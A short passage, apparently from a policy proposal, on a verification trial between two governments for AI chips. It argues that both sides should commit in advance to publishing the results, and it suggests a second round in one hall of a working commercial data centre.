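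Both governments should agree, before they know the results, to publish them. A host that withheld an embarrassing score from a test on old chips would be unlikely to report a real breach. The trial could not measure anyone's ability to find undeclared sites. A second round could move to one hall of a working commercial data centre, where the host would have real customers and secrets to protect.
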